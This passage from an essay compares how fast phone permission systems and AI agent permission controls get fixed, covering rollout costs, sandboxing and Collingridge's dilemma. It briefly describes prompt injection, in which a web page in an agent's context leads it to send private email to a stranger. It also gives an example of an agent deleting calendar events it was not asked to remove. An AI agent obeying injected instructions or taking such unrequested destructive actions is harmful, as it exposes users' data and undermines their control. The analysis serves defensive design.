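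The threat to advertising income probably helped delay Apple's tracking prompt. But Google also postponed its rules on photos and background location, where much less money was at stake, so complaints about workload may be enough to cause a delay. In the Doubao case, commercial interests probably sped up the correction, because the companies that stood to lose from the assistant could block it themselves.

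Fifteen cases that differ in many ways at once are too few to measure how much each factor contributed. The ability to force adoption has the strongest support, because comparing Google's delivery routes holds the company and much of its customer base constant.

### Why the agent changes were quick

The agent changes mostly avoided the difficulties that slowed the phone revisions. Claude Code's new default and Codex's auto-review reduced the number of prompts, which users welcomed. The Windows prompt did restrict access, but only testers had the feature. ByteDance restricted an assistant that had been on sale for about a week, and other companies had already blocked much of what ByteDance removed. The maintainers of the tool-connector standard published new rules quickly, but nobody knows how many servers follow them.

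None of these companies took important access away from a finished agent that many businesses relied on. OpenAI came closest in August 2026, when it tightened Codex by removing a shortcut and making the sandbox reject unclear requests. Codex was in ordinary use by then, but the change was much smaller than making every phone app request its permissions.

Apple's location changes show why relaxing a control can be quicker than tightening one. After Tile and other companies complained about iOS 13, Apple took about six months to make constant location access easier to get. Those companies knew what they had lost and could complain to newspapers and Congress, while a person whose photo library is open to too many apps may never notice. The agent changes are therefore weak evidence of how quickly a company could restrict a popular agent if its customers objected.

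### The cost of a slow rollout

A simple measure of exposure multiplies the rate of harm by the time that people spend without the new rule:

**exposure = h × Σ(1 − cₜ)**

*h* is the number of harmful incidents per month if nobody is covered, and *cₜ* is the average share of users covered during month *t*. The sum runs over the months until everyone is covered.

Suppose that an unprotected system with a million users has 100 incidents a month. If coverage rises in a straight line from zero to everyone, half the users are unprotected on average during the rollout. The sum is then half the rollout's length in months:

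| Length of rollout | Sum of uncovered shares | Incidents during rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 37 months | 18.5 | 1,850 |
| 1 month | 0.5 | 50 |

The harm rate in this illustration is invented. The 37 months run from Android 6.0's release to November 2018, when Google Play began requiring all app updates to target a recent Android version, according to Cunningham. Android's actual coverage did not rise in a straight line, and it was still incomplete in November 2018 because the rule exempted apps that were not updated.

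The total is larger if the count starts at the first warning, when researchers published their measurements of the old list. Android 6.0 came out 39 months later. Nobody had the new rule during that time, so at the same invented rate there would have been another 3,900 incidents, for a total of 5,750. Shortening the rollout from 37 months to one would have cut that total by 31%, to 3,950. Acting on the warning at once would have prevented more than twice as many incidents as the faster rollout.

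If 10% of users stay on old software that never receives the new rule, they add ten incidents a month for as long as they keep using it. Their risk may rise, because attackers can concentrate on them, as spyware makers did with Android's old permission rules.

The harm rate matters as much as the speed of an update. An agent that causes 37 times as many incidents per month as a phone app would cause as many in a one-month rollout as the app would in 37 months. Fast delivery can also spread a mistake. If a company sends everyone an update at once and it accidentally loosens a control, the users who have received it are at risk.

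### Whether agents are easier to correct

An agent that runs on its maker's servers can receive new rules without anyone installing an update. ChatGPT's agent mode, for example, uses a browser on OpenAI's computers. Michael and Roesner point out that agent makers often apply one security policy to all users of a product. This is a poor fit for people with unusual needs, but it lets the maker correct a bad policy for everyone at once.

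A few large companies also make many of the best-known agents. All five commercial products in Michael and Roesner's study came from Anthropic or OpenAI, though this partly reflects which products the researchers chose. Google, by contrast, has to work with hundreds of phone manufacturers on Android. Agent makers also release changes often. Anthropic made four major changes to how Claude Code handles approvals between October 2025 and August 2026, whereas Android usually gets one major version a year.

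These advantages largely disappear when people run agents on their own computers. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can work with a person's files, email and online accounts. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes agents of this kind as the "least centrally governed" of those available to the public. OpenClaw's public record of security faults grew to more than 100 entries between its release in November 2025 and the 2026 study. Its developers can publish a fix, but they cannot make every user install it. The agent can also change its own code, so copies on different computers may no longer match.

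Nvidia's NemoClaw offers a partial remedy. It runs an unmodified copy of OpenClaw inside a container that limits the agent's access to files and the internet. An employer could tighten those limits without waiting for OpenClaw's developers, much as Google used its store to protect people whose phones had old versions of Android.

Another obstacle is that agents like OpenClaw store passwords or keys for the services they use. If an attacker copies a key, updating the agent does not cancel it. The service that issued the key has to cancel it. Pirch and colleagues document the stored keys but do not measure how long they remain valid, so the size of this problem is unclear.

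There is even less evidence about business workflows. Anthropic gave large organisations longer to prepare for Claude Code's new default, which suggests it expected some disruption. A job that runs overnight could stop if a new rule required someone's approval. Companies that tracked delivery drivers had a similar problem with iOS 13's second location prompt.

Agents also lack a common store that could enforce a minimum standard. Pirch and colleagues report that online marketplaces offer more than a million "skills", sets of instructions that extend what an agent can do and sometimes include programs. Tool connectors have no common store either, and Microsoft's register covers only those on Windows computers.

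A company can probably correct an agent that runs on its own servers faster than Google could correct Android. But an agent that someone installed from the internet and connected to a dozen accounts may be harder to correct than an Android app, because no store can require its developer to update it.

### Apps request data, but agents choose actions

A weather app's developer knows before release that the app will need location, but an agent's data needs may not become clear until it is halfway through a task. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither phone system suits this way of working. A list shown at installation has to name the data in advance. Prompts during use work for an app that needs a few kinds of data, but an agent booking a trip might need a passport number, travel dates, a payment card and a calendar, and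 could interrupt the user for each one.

Even an agent's installed skills do not determine what it will do. Pirch and colleagues explain that a skill describes how to reach a goal, and the language model then chooses which tools to use. The same skill can lead to different actions with another model or another user's data. A reviewer who saw a skill work safely once could not be sure it would do so again, which would make store reviews less useful for skills than for phone apps.

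Broad permissions give an agent more ways to make mistakes. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an agent to find room in their calendar for a meeting, which the agent might do by deleting other events. A phone app with permission to change the calendar mostly exposes the user to whatever the developer programmed it to do, while an agent with the same permission can also make whatever changes the model selects to complete the task.

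Sharma and Grossman propose permissions that combine an action with a precise set of data. In the calendar example, it would work like this:

1. The user lets the agent read events in October and create new ones on October 15.
2. The agent tries to delete an event on October 15.
3. The system works out that deletion needs permission to write to that date.
4. It compares this with what the user has allowed, finds that the permission is missing, and blocks the deletion.

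The agent could still create the wrong event on October 15, because an access rule limits what the agent can do but doesn't ensure that it acts correctly. The calendar's developer also has to describe correctly which permission each action needs. These narrow permissions resemble limited photo access, but a person would have to choose many more of them.

Pirch and colleagues suggest borrowing from operating systems instead of relying on the model to behave well. They compare the language model to an untrusted user, and the software that runs it to the kernel, the core of an operating system that controls access to files and devices. The model can request access to anything, but the surrounding software controls which requests are granted. Android and iOS already treat apps this way, so this part of the phone design should carry over well.

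Isolation between programs is harder to copy from phones to agents. An operating system gives each program its own memory, while the agents in the study put the results of different tools into one shared text that the model reads. If a web page in that text contains an instruction, the model cannot reliably tell it apart from the user's. Permission to read email and permission to send messages may each be reasonable, but an agent with both could follow a hidden instruction to send private email to a stranger. None of the four agents the researchers tested resisted every attack. Giving each tool only the data it needs would help, but that requires a deeper redesign than adding a prompt.

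### Predicting what people would allow

Wu and colleagues tested whether software could make permission decisions as the user would. They asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary assistant. For each piece of data, participants could share it always, share it once, refuse once or refuse always. A quarter of the permission questions included data the assistant did not need.

The researchers then combined two ways of predicting the answers. A language model used the person's earlier decisions, along with details such as age and attitude to privacy. A second system, like those that recommend films, matched the person with others who had made similar choices. Together they predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly.

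That result is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always answered "share" would have been right 69% of the time. Participants had agreed to share in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the test data. Without any earlier decisions from the user, the researchers' system was right 66.9% of the time, slightly worse than always sharing. With the user's answers to between one and four earlier questions, its accuracy rose to 77.7%.

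The kind of mistake also matters. The full system would have shared 15.2% of the data that people never wanted to share. When it decided only the cases it was most confident about, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it left about three quarters of decisions to the user. That would still reduce prompts, though by much less than the 99.6% in OpenAI's auto-review example.

The test included only the answers "always" and "never". On average, participants chose one of these in fewer than half their decisions and otherwise wanted the assistant to ask again. The system therefore had to predict only firm preferences, but a real assistant would also have to recognise when someone has none.

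A system that learns from people's choices can also learn their mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that the assistant needed a piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time, so a system trained on those answers would learn to share unnecessary data without asking. The automatic checks in Claude Code and Codex instead look for dangerous or unrequested actions, including ones a tired user might approve. Prediction seems better suited to matters of taste, such as whether to share someone's music history, than to bank details, on which participants disagreed much more.

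### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a general form of the timing problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early on, people can easily change a technology but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution they would cause.

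Apple's tracking prompt fits this description well, because advertisers had built a large business around Apple's advertising identifier by the time Apple restricted it, and years of legal disputes followed. The list of permissions that Android showed at installation fits too, because many apps already relied on it by the time researchers measured how few people read it.

However, Google did not announce its new permission system until almost three years after those measurements, and Apple did not announce limited photo access until more than eight years after the first press report. For most of that time, Apple in particular knew about the problem and had the means to fix it. Collingridge's dilemma describes why companies miss an early chance to fix a fault, but in these cases companies also left faults alone for long periods when they knew about them, or easily could have.

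Giving users more control sometimes became easier as phone permission systems aged. Developers first had to do a lot of work to handle refused permissions. Once they had written that code, Google could add one-time grants and automatic resets with little extra work for them.

Collingridge's own answer was to prefer decisions whose mistakes people can find quickly and undo easily. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling complain that later writers often cite the dilemma but neglect his remedies, which include keeping several options open and limiting how much else comes to depend on a technology. Releasing an agent as a preview follows this advice. But *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, notes that a technology's effects become evident only as it spreads and other systems come to depend on it. A preview can therefore reveal a missing prompt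 within weeks without showing what will break once thousands of companies have built their work around the agent.

Croy objects that making a technology easy to correct costs money, and that a developer who cannot predict any harms cannot know how much to spend on it. A company racing to be first to market may reasonably choose a less flexible design. He also thinks Collingridge exaggerated how little people know in advance. The consequences of electric cars in 1990, for instance, were much easier to predict than those of the first cars.

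Agents are closer to the electric car in this respect. Google had written about approval fatigue more than a decade before Claude Code came out, but Anthropic still began with frequent prompts. Experience with phones had also shown that people need to narrow a permission, let it expire and withdraw it later. Michael and Roesner found that only six of 21 research proposals for agent permissions clearly let users change or withdraw a permission after setting it. Developers can predict that users will want to do this, so Croy's objection is weaker here than it would be against a general demand for flexibility. It is stronger for harms that phones did not have, such as an agent combining two reasonable permissions in an unexpected way.
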